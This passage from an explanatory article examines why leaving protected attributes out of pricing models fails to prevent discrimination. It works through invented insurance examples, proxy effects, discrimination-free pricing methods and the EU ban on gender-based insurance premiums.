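# Fairness Through Unawareness in Algorithmic Pricing: Why Removing Protected Attributes Leaves Discrimination in Place

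## What fairness through unawareness requires, and how it differs from group and individual fairness

Fairness through unawareness is the rule that a model is fair if protected attributes are not among its inputs. A protected attribute is a personal characteristic, such as race or gender, that law or social norms forbid as a basis for treating people differently. The rule can apply to any automated decision, such as hiring or parole. In algorithmic pricing, it applies to the statistical model that a seller fits to records of past customers and uses to set a price for each new customer based on their characteristics.

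In risk-based pricing, the model predicts the customer's expected cost to the seller. A motor insurer estimates what a driver with a given age, mileage and claims record will cost it next year, and a lender estimates how likely a borrower is to default and charges interest to match. In willingness-to-pay pricing, the model predicts how much the customer is likely to pay, which a shop might estimate from location or past purchases. Under fairness through unawareness, both kinds of seller leave race or gender out of the model's inputs.

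### The rule stated exactly

Fairness through unawareness requires the price p to be a function of the permitted characteristics X and never of the protected attribute D. For an attribute with two values, this means p(x, 0) = p(x, 1) for every x, the condition that *Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) sets out for a bank's lending decisions. Under the rule as stated in *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017), an algorithm is fair so long as protected attributes are "not explicitly used in the decision-making process". A risk-based seller who follows the rule ordinarily charges the unawareness price, E[Y | X], the expected cost Y of a customer given only the permitted characteristics.

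The equation constrains the finished price but not how the model is fitted. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, mentions methods in which the learning algorithm has access to the protected attribute during training but the resulting model cannot use it to make predictions. A price built that way satisfies p(x, 0) = p(x, 1), though it violates the rule if the rule is read as a ban on all use of D. The equation also places no limit on X, which can include postcode, surname, shopping history and taste in music.

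### Who named it

The name evidently plays on the title of a paper that argued against the idea, *Fairness Through Awareness* by Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011, presented at a conference in 2012). They wanted decision-makers to be aware of how similar people are for the task at hand. They call ignoring sex or race "fairness through blindness" and never use the word "unawareness". Their appendix of discriminatory practices includes replacing the explicit test for group membership with another test that is equivalent in practice, which defeats this approach. They also point out that deleting the "sex" and "interested in" fields from a Facebook profile almost surely does not hide that someone is gay, because an earlier study had predicted men's orientation from the stated preferences of their male friends.

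In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) call "fairness through unawareness" a naïve approach. They write that it is ineffective because of "redundant encodings", other features from which one can predict the protected attribute, and they cite work from 2008 for this point.

Credit for the rule often goes to Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues for *The Case for Process Fairness in Learning*, a symposium paper of December 2016. Kusner and colleagues cite it in connection with the rule, and Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, says that the same group first proposed the rule in 2018. The 2016 paper never uses the phrase "fairness through unawareness". It proposes "process fairness", the share of people who think that every one of a model's inputs is fair to use, and by that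 measure postcode could be as objectionable as race. The 2018 paper, *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, also concerns the fairness of the decision process. Kusner and colleagues, who named the rule, turned the phrase into a numbered definition in March 2017. They praised its simplicity but repeated the objection that the remaining features can carry the same information. The practice is older than the name, since earlier researchers had left race and gender out of their models because the law prohibits their use. Tschantz records two more names for the rule, "blindness" and "treatment parity".

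The objection matters more in some datasets than in others. In *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to predict the protected attribute from the rest of the data. They measured each classifier by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member of the group above a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.98 for ethnicity in a dataset on violent crime rates, 0.93 for gender in a well-known income dataset, 0.79 for age in a German credit dataset, and 0.69 for race in records of American criminal defendants. Deleting the protected attribute therefore hides very little in the income data but a good deal in the defendants' records.

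### Four drivers and the group standards

Other definitions of fairness are based on results instead of inputs, and they conflict with the rule and with one another. For example, an invented motor insurer serves a town with two groups, A and B. Everyone in group A lives in the north and everyone in group B lives in the south. The insurer charges low-mileage drivers in the north £300 and everyone else £600. Each of the four drivers below represents 100 similar people. Nobody claims more than once a year, and each claim costs the insurer £5,000.

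| Driver | Group | Mileage | Area | Claims per 100 drivers | Expected cost | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | A | low | north | 6 | £300 | £300 |
| Ben | A | high | north | 12 | £600 | £600 |
| Cara | B | low | south | 8 | £400 | £600 |
| Dev | B | high | south | 16 | £800 | £600 |

These prices satisfy fairness through unawareness because they depend only on mileage and area. They also look justified by cost, since Ann pays what people like her cost the insurer, and the three drivers who pay £600 cost £600 on average. But area identifies the group exactly in this town, so an insurer loses no information by deleting the group column.

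Demographic parity, which Dwork and colleagues call statistical parity, requires the distribution of prices to be the same in every protected group. The insurer fails this standard because half of group A pays £300 and nobody in group B does.

A difference in price between the groups might be harmless if they drive different distances. Conditional demographic parity allows for this by comparing only customers who have the same legitimate risk factors. Mougan Navarro traces it to legal scholars who wanted a measure in line with the case law of the European Court of Justice. If mileage is the legitimate factor, the comparison is between Ann at £300 and Cara at £600, and the insurer fails again. If area also counts as legitimate, no member of group A shares both a mileage and an area with any member of group B, so there is nobody to compare and the same prices pass. The result depends on which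 factors someone has decided to call legitimate, and the formula does not determine that.

Equalised odds, defined by Hardt and colleagues, requires the decision to be independent of the protected attribute among people with the same outcome. Here, that means among drivers who went on to claim and, separately, among those who did not. Of the drivers who claimed, 6 of 18 in group A had paid the lower price of £300, compared with none of 24 in group B. Of those who never claimed, 94 of 182 in group A (about 52%) had paid it, compared with none of 176 in group B. The insurer therefore fails both conditions. Equal opportunity, a weaker version, requires only that people with the good outcome have the same chance of the good decision. The insurer fails this too, because claim-free drivers in group B have no chance of the lower price.

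Predictive parity reverses the condition by requiring that people who receive the same prediction have the same outcomes on average, whichever group they belong to. Among drivers who pay £600, group A has 12 claims per 100 (Ben) and group B has 24 per 200 (Cara and Dev together), which is the same rate. Nobody in group B pays £300, so the groups can't be compared at that price, and the insurer passes the test. An actuary might, with some reason, consider this test sufficient. Charpentier (2022), in *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models*, describes the economist Gary Becker's view that statistical efficiency should be the only criterion, and says this is more or less what actuaries mean by a fair classification.

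Now suppose the insurer gives up its two rates and charges everyone £525, the average cost of all four drivers. The results change.

| Standard | Prices of £300 and £600 | One price of £525 |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness through unawareness | met | met |
| Demographic parity | broken | met |
| Conditional demographic parity (given mileage) | broken | met |
| Equalised odds | broken | met |
| Predictive parity | met | broken |
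| Individual fairness (distance = gap in expected cost) | broken | met |

Predictive parity now fails because people who pay the same £525 claim at different rates, 9 per 100 in group A and 12 per 100 in group B. No other price list would satisfy both predictive parity and equalised odds. Kusner and colleagues cite the general result that the two standards cannot both hold when the outcome is associated with the protected attribute and the prediction is imperfect. The single price also charges Ann £225 more than she costs the insurer, so a rival could win her by charging less.

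Hardt and colleagues make two objections to demographic parity. It rules out even a perfect prediction when the actual outcome differs between groups. It also permits careless decisions, because a lender could accept qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from another as long as the acceptance rates matched. Dwork and colleagues imagine someone doing this on purpose, choosing unqualified members of a minority to build up a bad record that will justify turning the minority away later.

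### Individual fairness, and unawareness as its weakest form

The last row of the table comes from Dwork and colleagues, who compare pairs of people and not groups. They assume a distance d(x, y) between any two people, small when the two are alike for the purpose of the decision. The decision rule gives each person a probability distribution over outcomes, and the gap between two people's distributions may be at most d(x, y). Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. For a price, which is a single number, it becomes

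|p(x) − p(y)| ≤ d(x, y).

If the distance between two drivers is the gap in their expected cost, the condition requires that their prices differ by no more than that gap. On the insurer's two-rate list, Ann's price differs by £300 from Ben's, Dev's and Cara's. Her expected cost differs by £300 from Ben's and £500 from Dev's, so those pairs meet the condition, but it differs by only £100 from Cara's, so that pair breaks it. The other three pairs meet it because they pay identical prices. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) applies the same check to a table of job applicants, scaling differences such as years of experience by the largest difference in the data and marking each pair whose predictions are further apart than the applicants are.

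Individual fairness depends on the distance chosen, and Dwork and colleagues concede that justifying one is among the hardest parts of their scheme. They want it to be public and open to revision, and expect that a regulator would typically impose it or a civil rights organisation would propose it. If a regulator thought that living in the south was a real difference between drivers, it could write that into the distance, and Cara's price would then satisfy individual fairness.

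Fairness through unawareness uses the least demanding distance available. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) classes it as a form of individual fairness in which two people count as similar only if their non-sensitive attributes are identical, and judges it too permissive. The rule requires equal prices only for customers who match on every permitted characteristic. No two of the four drivers have the same mileage and area, so the rule doesn't limit how their prices compare with one another. Real sellers have data on far more than two characteristics, and each one added weakens the rule because fewer customers match on all of them.

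Individual fairness does not guarantee equal treatment of groups either. Dwork and colleagues prove that their condition implies statistical parity between two groups only if the "earthmover distance" between them is small. This distance is the smallest average shift needed to turn one group into the other. The same reasoning applies to prices. Turning group A's expected costs into group B's means moving £300 to £400 and £600 to £800, an average shift of £150, so a price list that meets the condition can leave the groups' average prices up to £150 apart. The insurer's two-rate list has averages of £450 and £600, which are also £150 apart, but it breaks the condition for Ann and Cara, and an auditor who looked only at averages would miss the violation.

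Kusner and colleagues define a further standard, counterfactual fairness. A decision is fair to someone if it would have been the same had they belonged to a different group and everything caused by group membership had changed too. Whether Cara's price passes depends on whether she would have lived in the north as a member of group A, which a table of prices can't show. In their car insurance example, aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no worse than anyone else. An insurer that sees the car's colour but not the driver's race charges extra for red, and so overcharges members of that race. A model that includes race can adjust for that race's preference for red, so that the remaining effect of colour reflects only aggression. Kusner and colleagues show that in a linear model, the regression that includes race is counterfactually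 fair, and omitting race, as unawareness requires, makes it unfair.

### Why sellers and regulators adopt it anyway

An auditor can check the unawareness rule simply by reading the list of inputs to see whether race is on it. Every other standard applied to the four drivers also required group membership, claims records, a choice of legitimate factors or an agreed distance between drivers. Testing equalised odds, for instance, requires the joint distribution of decision, protected attribute and outcome. A seller can follow the unawareness rule without asking customers their race or storing the answer.

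Fairness through unawareness also closely fits one half of discrimination law. American lawyers separate disparate treatment, which is using a protected attribute, from disparate impact, which is a neutral rule that harms a protected group without adequate justification. European law draws roughly the same line between direct and indirect discrimination. Leaving the attribute out is an obvious way to avoid a charge of disparate treatment, but it does not answer a charge of disparate impact. However, a seller that uses race to shrink a racial gap in its prices may invite a disparate treatment charge while trying to avoid a disparate impact charge. The law's focus on individuals also fits unawareness. Charpentier notes that the right to equal treatment belongs to a person and not to a group, whereas insurance works on group averages. Computer scientists use these legal terms loosely. Mougan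 Navarro classes demographic parity as disparate treatment because it can be computed without outcome data, while Grgić-Hlača and colleagues tie equal proportions across groups to disparate impact.

*Protecting the Protected Group* calls unawareness "perhaps the most intuitive fairness criterion" and notes that lawyers promote it in the labour and insurance markets. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues studied similar intuitions outside pricing, asking 100 American online workers which facts it is fair to use in predicting whether an offender will reoffend. Only 21% accepted race and 26% accepted gender, against 95% for the number of prior offences. When asked to suppose that the feature made predictions more accurate, 42% accepted race and 55% accepted gender. When asked to suppose that it made black people more likely to be rated high-risk than white people, only 17% and 24% did. The sample was small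 and 84 of the workers were white, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, a good part of the public's dislike of race as an input seems to depend on what using it would do, which the unawareness rule does not consider.

Fairness through unawareness can also hurt the people it should protect. *Protecting the Protected Group* gives an example in which the rule leaves the bank and both groups of borrowers worse off. This can happen when a permitted feature predicts repayment differently in different groups. Suppose that two thirds of applicants with a certain employment history repay in one group and one third in the other, that the groups are equally large, and that the bank breaks even at a 60% repayment rate. A bank that knows each applicant's group lends to those in the first group. A bank that doesn't know sees a repayment rate of one half and lends to no one. Dwork and colleagues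 make a similar point about recruitment. If the most talented minority students go into engineering while the most talented majority students go into finance, an employer that ignores group membership and hires from finance misses the most talented minority students.

### Fairness under unawareness

Fairness through unawareness is different from the similarly named "fairness under unawareness," the problem of measuring disparities between groups when nobody has recorded which group each person belongs to. Auditors face this problem, and sellers contribute to it when they follow the unawareness rule by not collecting the protected attribute.

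When a firm has no data on a protected attribute, the usual way to measure disparities is to estimate who belongs to each group. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, examine methods that estimate race from surname and place of residence, which firms sometimes use to check their compliance with the law. One common method assigns a person to a group once the estimated probability passes a threshold, then compares the groups as if those labels were true. In practice such methods tend to exaggerate disparities, and Chen and colleagues identify the sources of error that make the estimate too high or too low. Their alternative uses the probabilities as weights, so that someone with a 70% chance of belonging to a group counts as 0.7 of a member. That estimate can also be wrong if the outcome is still related to true membership among people with the same surname and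 place of residence. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) studies the same problem, mainly using the demographic parity gap. A firm can therefore comply fully with fairness through unawareness and still have no reliable measure of how its prices affect any group.

Surname and address are proxy variables, meaning they are statistically related to a protected attribute and can stand in for it. Proxies become more common as a seller's data gains columns, because features that each reveal little about a customer's race or gender can reveal most of it in combination. Computer scientists call this redundant encoding, since the remaining features still encode the deleted attribute.

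## A health insurance price set without gender: the arithmetic of a proxy

*Discrimination-free insurance pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) uses an invented portfolio of 589 health insurance policies, small enough to work through by hand, to show how a deleted attribute gets back into a price. The insurer may charge smokers more than non-smokers but, as in the European Union, may not price on gender. The policyholders made 112 claims, and 85% of the smokers are women. Such a mix is unusual, but Lindholm and colleagues point out that smoking was more common among women than men in Sweden during the 2000s.

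Each cell of the table gives claims divided by policies.

| | Women | Men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 32/133 = 0.241 | 4/24 = 0.167 | 36/157 = 0.229 |
| Non-smokers | 28/131 = 0.214 | 48/301 = 0.159 | 76/432 = 0.176 |
| Everyone | 60/264 = 0.227 | 52/325 = 0.160 | 112/589 = 0.190 |

Claims per policy can serve as the price. If every claim cost £1,000, a rate of 0.229 would mean a premium of £229 before expenses and profit. The four rates for smokers and non-smokers under "Women" and "Men" are the full-information prices, the expected cost given both smoking and gender. The right-hand column pools women and men to give the unawareness prices, 0.229 for smokers and 0.176 for non-smokers.

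The surcharge for smoking is therefore 0.053 claims per policy, which is more than smoking adds for anybody in the portfolio. Women who smoke claim 0.027 more than women who don't, and men who smoke claim 0.007 more than men who don't. The rest of the surcharge comes from gender, as the smokers' price shows when it is split into its parts:

36/157 = (32/133) × (133/157) + (4/24) × (24/157) = 0.241 × 85% + 0.167 × 15% = 0.229.

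The price for smokers is an average of the women's and men's rates, weighted by each gender's share of smokers. For non-smokers, the women's rate has a weight of only 30%. A customer who ticks "smoker" therefore pays more both because smokers claim more and because a far larger share of them are women, who claim more than men.

### Why the unawareness price depends on gender

The same rewriting works with any number of inputs. For a customer with permitted characteristics x and a protected attribute D,

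μ(x) = Σ μ(x, d) · P(D = d | X = x), summed over the values d of the attribute.

Here μ(x) is the unawareness price E[Y | X = x] and μ(x, d) is the full-information price E[Y | X = x, D = d]. The unawareness price is the average of the full-information prices, weighted by the probability of belonging to each group given x. This follows from the law of total expectation, so it applies whether the insurer estimates its prices with a table, a regression or a neural network. The insurer doesn't have to calculate these probabilities or hold any data on gender. The smokers' claims records already reflect the probabilities, because most of the people who made those claims are women.

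The dependence on gender disappears in two situations. The first is when X and D are independent, so the weights are the same for every x. In the portfolio, women would then make up 44.8% of both smokers and non-smokers, the same as their share of all policies, and knowing whether a customer smokes would not help predict their gender. The second is when D makes no difference to expected cost among people with the same X. Then μ(x, d) is the same for every d, and the weights don't matter.

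Real inputs fall between these cases. Lindholm and colleagues note that in some parts of the world, native language closely identifies race but has little effect of its own on claims, so it would act almost purely as a proxy. Diabetes is harder because it raises health costs directly, but some ethnic groups may also be more prone to it, so a surcharge for diabetes can contain a surcharge for ethnicity. Lindholm and colleagues want the insurer to keep diabetes in the model and remove only the surcharge for ethnicity.

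The unawareness price has the smallest squared error of any price an insurer can build from X, but some of that accuracy comes from what X reveals about D, so better modelling does not remove the problem. As the insurer adds inputs that predict gender more closely, the unawareness price approaches the full-information price. In the invented town with four drivers, where area identifies the group exactly, each driver would pay the same under an unawareness price based on mileage and area as under a price based on group membership.

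### How much of the surcharge stands in for gender

For a linear model there is a formula for the amount that a proxy absorbs. Žliobaitė (2017), in *Fairness-aware machine learning*, supposes that an outcome follows

y = b₀ + b₁x + βs + e,

where x is a permitted input, s is the protected attribute and e is random noise that averages zero. Someone who leaves out s and fits a straight line to x alone will find a slope of b₁ + Δ instead of b₁, where

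Δ = β · Cov(x, s) / Var(x).

Econometricians call Δ omitted-variable bias. It equals the attribute's own effect on the outcome, β, multiplied by the average change in s when x rises by one. Δ is zero in the two harmless situations, where either factor is zero, and otherwise more data doesn't shrink it.

In Žliobaitė's invented example, the monthly salary is 1,000, plus 100 for each year of education, minus 500 for immigrants. Immigrants in the data have less education on average. A regression without ethnicity estimates a base salary of 602 and adds 128 for each year of education. The extra 28 per year comes from the pay penalty for immigrants, which the regression attributes to their shorter schooling. An employer who used this model to recommend salaries would penalise everyone with little education too heavily, and most of those people are immigrants.

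In the 589 policies, a regression of claims on smoking and gender together puts the effect of being a woman at 0.058 and the effect of smoking at 0.022. The share of women is 54 percentage points higher among smokers than among non-smokers. Under the formula, leaving out gender therefore adds 0.058 × 0.54 = 0.031 to the smoking coefficient, raising it to 0.053, the surcharge in the unawareness price. Nearly 60% of the surcharge stands in for gender, and this part of a permitted variable's effect on price is proxy discrimination.

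In *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, Huang and Hooker (2026) turn the comparison of coefficients into an audit. An auditor regresses prices on the suspect variable and the accepted risk factors, once without the protected attribute and once with it. Huang and Hooker flag the variable if its coefficient shifts by more than 10%, a threshold they describe as a judgment, and the shift is statistically significant. They took the comparison from Pope and Sydnor's *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (2011).

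Adding gender to a regression of claims cuts the smoking coefficient by nearly 60%, but adding it to a regression of the insurer's quoted prices changes nothing, because the unawareness price depends only on smoking. An auditor who had only the price list would therefore clear this insurer. Adding gender to the price regression can shift the coefficient only if the regression leaves errors that are related to gender. Such errors can arise when the price depends on inputs that the auditor left out, or depends on the included inputs in a way that a linear regression can't match, as when an insurer multiplies its surcharges together.

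Tschantz describes another limitation of the method. Some fitting procedures split an effect between two inputs that carry the same information. Ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, can give each input a coefficient of 0.5 when both are included and a coefficient of 1 when only one is. This doubling shows only that the inputs overlap, not which of them drives the cost.

### Averaging gender out

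An insurer could avoid the proxy by dropping smoking as well as gender, but it would then lose a real predictor of claims. Pope and Sydnor proposed a method that keeps such variables but removes their proxy effects, and it predicts better than a model that excludes them. Their abstract gives zip codes and credit scores as examples, though their data came from the Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services system, which American states use to choose unemployed people for help with finding work. Lindholm and colleagues describe their own procedure as essentially the same, with a justification from probability theory and a correction for the total premium.

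The insurer first fits the model with gender included, which here means calculating the four full-information rates. It then averages the women's rate and the men's rate with the same weights for every customer. If the weights are the shares of women and men in the whole portfolio, 44.8% and 55.2%, the new prices are

smokers: 0.241 × 44.8% + 0.167 × 55.2% = 0.200,

non-smokers: 0.214 × 44.8% + 0.159 × 55.2% = 0.184.

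Lindholm and colleagues call the result the discrimination-free price and write it, for any model, as

h(x) = Σ μ(x, d) · P*(D = d).

This differs from the identity for the unawareness price only in its weights, P*, which no longer depend on x. The surcharge for smoking falls from 0.053 to 0.016, which is the average of the 0.027 that smoking adds for women and the 0.007 that it adds for men. (The regression gave 0.022 because it assumed that being a woman adds the same amount for smokers and non-smokers.)

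The insurer uses gender to fit the model but not to quote a price. Two customers with the same smoking habits pay the same, so the finished price satisfies fairness through unawareness.

Under some assumptions, the price also has a causal meaning. Suppose gender affects both smoking and claims, smoking affects claims, and no hidden factor influences more than one of the three. Then h(x), with the portfolio's own weights, is the expected cost of a randomly chosen policyholder if we could set whether that person smokes. The unawareness price for a smoker is the expected cost of someone observed to smoke, who is probably a woman. The formula can be used without these assumptions, but the causal interpretation depends on them.

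Žliobaitė recommends the linear version of the same repair. The analyst fits the regression with the protected attribute and replaces its term, βs, with a constant. In the salary example, this restores the 100 for each year of education. The choice of constant depends on a judgment about which group's pay was right. Choosing zero means taking the natives' pay as correct, and choosing β means taking the immigrants' pay as correct. Žliobaitė suggests an average of zero and β, weighted by each group's share of the data. Yang and Dobbie (2020) also offer two simple statistical methods that remove both the direct and the proxy effects of race, even when every input correlates with race. They argue that their algorithms uphold the American constitutional principle of equal protection.

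### The missing 1.23 claims

The discrimination-free prices don't quite cover the insurer's claims. With unrounded prices, 0.200 × 157 + 0.184 × 432 comes to 110.77, against 112 claims. The shortfall arises because the gap between women's and men's claims is 0.074 among smokers but 0.054 among non-smokers. The fixed weights treat women as if they were spread evenly over the portfolio, which in effect moves about 63 women from the smokers to the non-smokers. The extra cost of a woman over a man is 0.02 lower there, and 63 × 0.02 is roughly the shortfall. If the gap were the same in both groups, the total would match the claims.

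Lindholm and colleagues suggest several corrections. The insurer can add the same amount to every price, here 0.002, or raise every price by the same percentage, here 1.1%. It can also change the weights. Putting 48.3% on women instead of 44.8% gives prices of 0.202 and 0.186, which bring in exactly 112. In this portfolio the three corrections give prices within 0.001 of each other. They can differ more in a larger tariff, where a flat adjustment might produce negative prices. If the attribute has more than two values, many sets of weights would bring in the required total, and Lindholm and colleagues choose the set closest to the real shares. When the uncorrected prices fall short, this choice tends to add most to the prices of customers whose cost depends most on the protected attribute.

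| Price | Smokers | Non-smokers | Total | Women's share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-information | women 0.241, men 0.167 | women 0.214, men 0.159 | 112 | 53.6% |
| Unawareness | 0.229 | 0.176 | 112 | 47.8% |
| Discrimination-free, 44.8% weight on women | 0.200 | 0.184 | 110.77 | 45.7% |
| Discrimination-free, 48.3% weight on women | 0.202 | 0.186 | 112 | 45.8% |

Women hold 44.8% of the policies and cause 53.6% of the claims. They pay less than they cost under the unawareness price, and even less under the discrimination-free price. An actuary who thinks everyone should pay their expected cost could call this a subsidy from men to women, which the discrimination-free price increases. Lindholm and colleagues don't dispute that. They take the legal ban on pricing by gender as given and ask whether women's extra cost is spread evenly across all customers. Under the unawareness price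 it falls mainly on smokers, who are mainly women.

The repair also raises the price for some women. Non-smokers, who include 131 of the 264 women, pay 0.008 more than under the unawareness price, while smokers pay 0.029 less. The unawareness price was furthest from cost for the 24 men who smoke, who paid 0.229 and cost 0.167.

The discrimination-free price is less accurate than the price that simply omits gender, but most of the loss in accuracy comes from omitting gender. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) compares prices for a simulated health insurer whose true costs are known exactly. It measures accuracy by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted and true claim distributions match. In thousandths, the divergence was 0.22 for a neural network that used gender, 6.3 for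 the true unawareness price and 7.9 for the true discrimination-free price.

### The repair needs the data that unawareness deletes

An insurer can't average over gender without knowing the claim rate of each gender, and an insurer that follows the unawareness rule may never have collected that information. Lindholm and colleagues accept this as a serious obstacle. Insurers can often find out gender, but customers may find questions about religion or sexual orientation strange and intrusive, and some would give false answers. Collecting such data could also face a legal challenge.

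The insurer still needs the protected attribute, but only for some past customers. The multi-task network is a neural network that can be trained on portfolios where some customers' protected attributes are missing. It uses only permitted characteristics as inputs, and predicts both the customer's group and a separate expected cost for each group. These predictions let it learn from customers whose gender isn't recorded. It was more accurate than a network trained only on customers with complete records, especially when gender was missing for most customers.

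Another reply is to use gender data that has been deliberately falsified. In *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes*, Zhang, Liu and Shi (2026) suppose that a trusted third party holds a record of each customer's gender, with some entries changed at random. The insurer sends its other data to the third party, which fits the model and sends back prices. With two genders, each entry stays true with probability π and is switched otherwise. If π were 80% in the health portfolio, which has 264 women and 325 men, about 276 customers would be recorded as women, made up of 80% of the women and 20% of the men. Anyone who knew π could work back from 276 to 264, but could not be sure of any one customer's gender. Zhang and colleagues use a similar correction to recover the expected cost of each gender.

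This privacy makes the estimates less accurate. In a simulation of 5,000 customers, accuracy fell a little when π went from 0.9 to 0.8 and much more when it went from 0.8 to 0.7. At 0.5 the entries would carry no information. If the third party doesn't know π, for instance because the errors come from customers' misreporting, it has to estimate π from a type of customer whose gender is certain. Zhang and colleagues tried this on 1,338 American health insurance records, and the estimate came out too low at all three noise levels. Underestimating π does more damage than overestimating it. The method therefore addresses the privacy objection better than the objection that customers lie.

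### Combinations that do not exist

The repair also needs claims data for every combination of permitted and protected characteristics, and some combinations may not occur. Lindholm and colleagues imagine an insurer whose education categories include "girls' college". No man has attended one, so the expected cost of a man from a girls' college is undefined. The insurer can still set prices by putting all the weight on women for every customer. If there is also a "boys' college" category, no weights will work. The insurer must then use broader education categories or assume something it can't check, such as that the percentage difference between women's and men's costs is the same for every college.

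Area and group also coincide in the invented town, so claims records can't separate their effects. If the insurer drops area and prices on mileage alone, it charges £350 for low mileage and £700 for high. That removes any proxy for group, but the price no longer reflects any real difference between northern and southern roads.

The discrimination-free price is also sensitive to rare combinations of customer characteristics. The health portfolio has only 24 men who smoke, and they made four claims. Their claim rate has a weight of 55% in the discrimination-free price for all 157 smokers, compared with 15% in the unawareness price. One more claim from this group would raise the smokers' unawareness price by 0.006 and their discrimination-free price by 0.023, which is more than the whole remaining surcharge for smoking. Real insurers have more customers but also more inputs, so some combinations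 are still likely to have few customers. A statistical model can estimate claim rates for these combinations using data from similar customers, but the accuracy of the price then depends on the model's assumptions.

### When a proxy hides a risk

The repair cuts the surcharge for smoking by 70%, but smokers still pay for the cost of smoking, because the part it removes came from smoking acting as a proxy for gender. Lindholm and colleagues show this proxy effect with a simulated insurer whose coverage includes childbirth costs for women aged 20 to 40. They trained a neural network on age and smoking, without gender, in a population where 80% of smokers are women, and the network charged smokers more for childbirth.

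If most smokers are men, the error goes the other way. Suppose the health portfolio keeps its four claim rates, its 264 women and its 157 smokers, but only 20% of the smokers are women. The unawareness price is then 0.181 for smokers and 0.189 for non-smokers. Smokers get a discount because they are mostly men, who claim less, even though smoking raises the claim rate of both women and men. The discrimination-free prices are still 0.200 and 0.184, since they don't depend on how many of the smokers are women. In this population, using the discrimination-free prices makes the price more sensitive to smoking.

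### A price with no proxy that fails three group standards

Removing a proxy does not by itself satisfy the group standards that the four drivers illustrated. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, constructed an example where proxy discrimination can't occur and checked it against three of those standards. The example has two permitted characteristics, X₁ and X₂, and a protected attribute, D, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. X₁ and X₂ are independent, and their correlations with D are 0.1 and 0.9 respectively.

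A customer's claim Y is normally distributed with mean X₁ and variance 1 + X₂². The expected cost is X₁, and X₂ affects only how widely claims vary around it. D has no effect on claims among customers with the same X₁ and X₂. This is one of the harmless situations, and the full-information price, the unawareness price and the discrimination-free price all equal X₁.

The price fails demographic parity because X₁ has a correlation of 0.1 with D.

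The price also fails equalised odds, because it still varies with D among customers with the same claim. The average squared price is 0.604 among customers whose claim is 0, and 0.520 among those who also have D = 0.

The paper's strict form of predictive parity requires the whole distribution of claims to be the same for everyone who pays the same price. The variance of claims among customers at any one price is 2, but it varies with D because D predicts X₂. At a price of 0, the variance is about 1.2 for customers with D = 0 and about 4.5 for those with D = 2, so the price fails this test too.

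The last failure matters less than the other two. For the two-rate motor insurer, predictive parity required only that people who pay the same price have the same claims on average, and this price meets that requirement. Everyone who pays X₁ has an expected cost of X₁, whatever their D. The same holds whenever D has no effect on expected cost among people with the same X. Lindholm and colleagues suggest looking for weaker versions of the standards that don't depend on the full distribution.

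Their main complaint is about demographic parity. The correlation between X₁ and D belongs to one insurer's customers, and another insurer's customers might show none. The second insurer could then price on X₁ alone while the first could not, although X₁ predicts cost equally well for both. The first insurer could still charge (81X₁ − 9X₂)/82, so they overstate the problem when they say it could charge only a flat price. This price is uncorrelated with D and, because all the variables are jointly normal, independent of it. Its correlation with expected cost is 0.99. But it makes customers pay less for a high X₂, which has no bearing on their expected cost, only because X₂ also predicts D and so offsets the link between X₁ and D.

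The same mismatch appears in the health portfolio on a smaller scale. Under the discrimination-free price, women pay 0.192 on average and men 0.185. This price fails demographic parity because women smoke more and smoking itself raises costs. Conditional demographic parity has the opposite weakness. If smoking counts as a legitimate factor, smokers are compared only with other smokers. They all pay the same, so the unawareness price passes even though it still uses smoking as a proxy for gender.

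A regulator who objects to any gap between what women and men pay has reason to use demographic parity, although it also forbids some price differences that reflect cost. Neither parity test can detect from the price list whether smoking is acting as a proxy for gender, so a regulator who objects only to that needs claims records that include gender.

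## The European ban on gender in insurance prices

The invented health insurer followed a real rule. Since 21 December 2012, insurers in the European Union have had to leave gender out of the price of any new policy. The change applied fairness through unawareness to one attribute in every member state at once, so comparing prices before and after gives some evidence of how much of a gender gap other variables can restore.

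### From the directive to the Test-Achats judgment

The European Commission proposed ending gender-based insurance premiums. According to the Society of Actuaries in Ireland's *The draft EU Directive on equal insurance premiums for men and women* (2004), the proposal described treating men and women differently as "morally unacceptable", even where statistics supported doing so. National ministers adopted the law in December 2004 as *Council Directive 2004/113/EC* (2004). Article 5(1) provides that, in new contracts, the use of sex as a factor must not lead to differences in individuals' premiums and benefits. However, Article 5(2) let governments permit proportionate differences where sex was a determining factor in assessing risk and accurate actuarial data supported this.

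Every government used the exception to allow gender in life insurance pricing. The rules for car insurance varied more, and at least eight countries, including Belgium and the Netherlands, already kept gender out of those prices.

Two individuals and the Belgian consumer organisation Test-Achats challenged Belgium's use of the exception, and the Belgian Constitutional Court referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union. Advocate General Kokott (2010), the court's adviser on the case, recommended striking the exception down. According to EUbusiness, one of her reasons was that life expectancy depends above all on a person's work, social surroundings, diet, use of stimulants and drugs, and leisure. On this reasoning, gender is a proxy for these factors, and insurers should look at the factors themselves. The Irish actuaries had already disputed this for car and income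 protection insurance, saying that the differences between the sexes remain after allowing for every other measurable factor.

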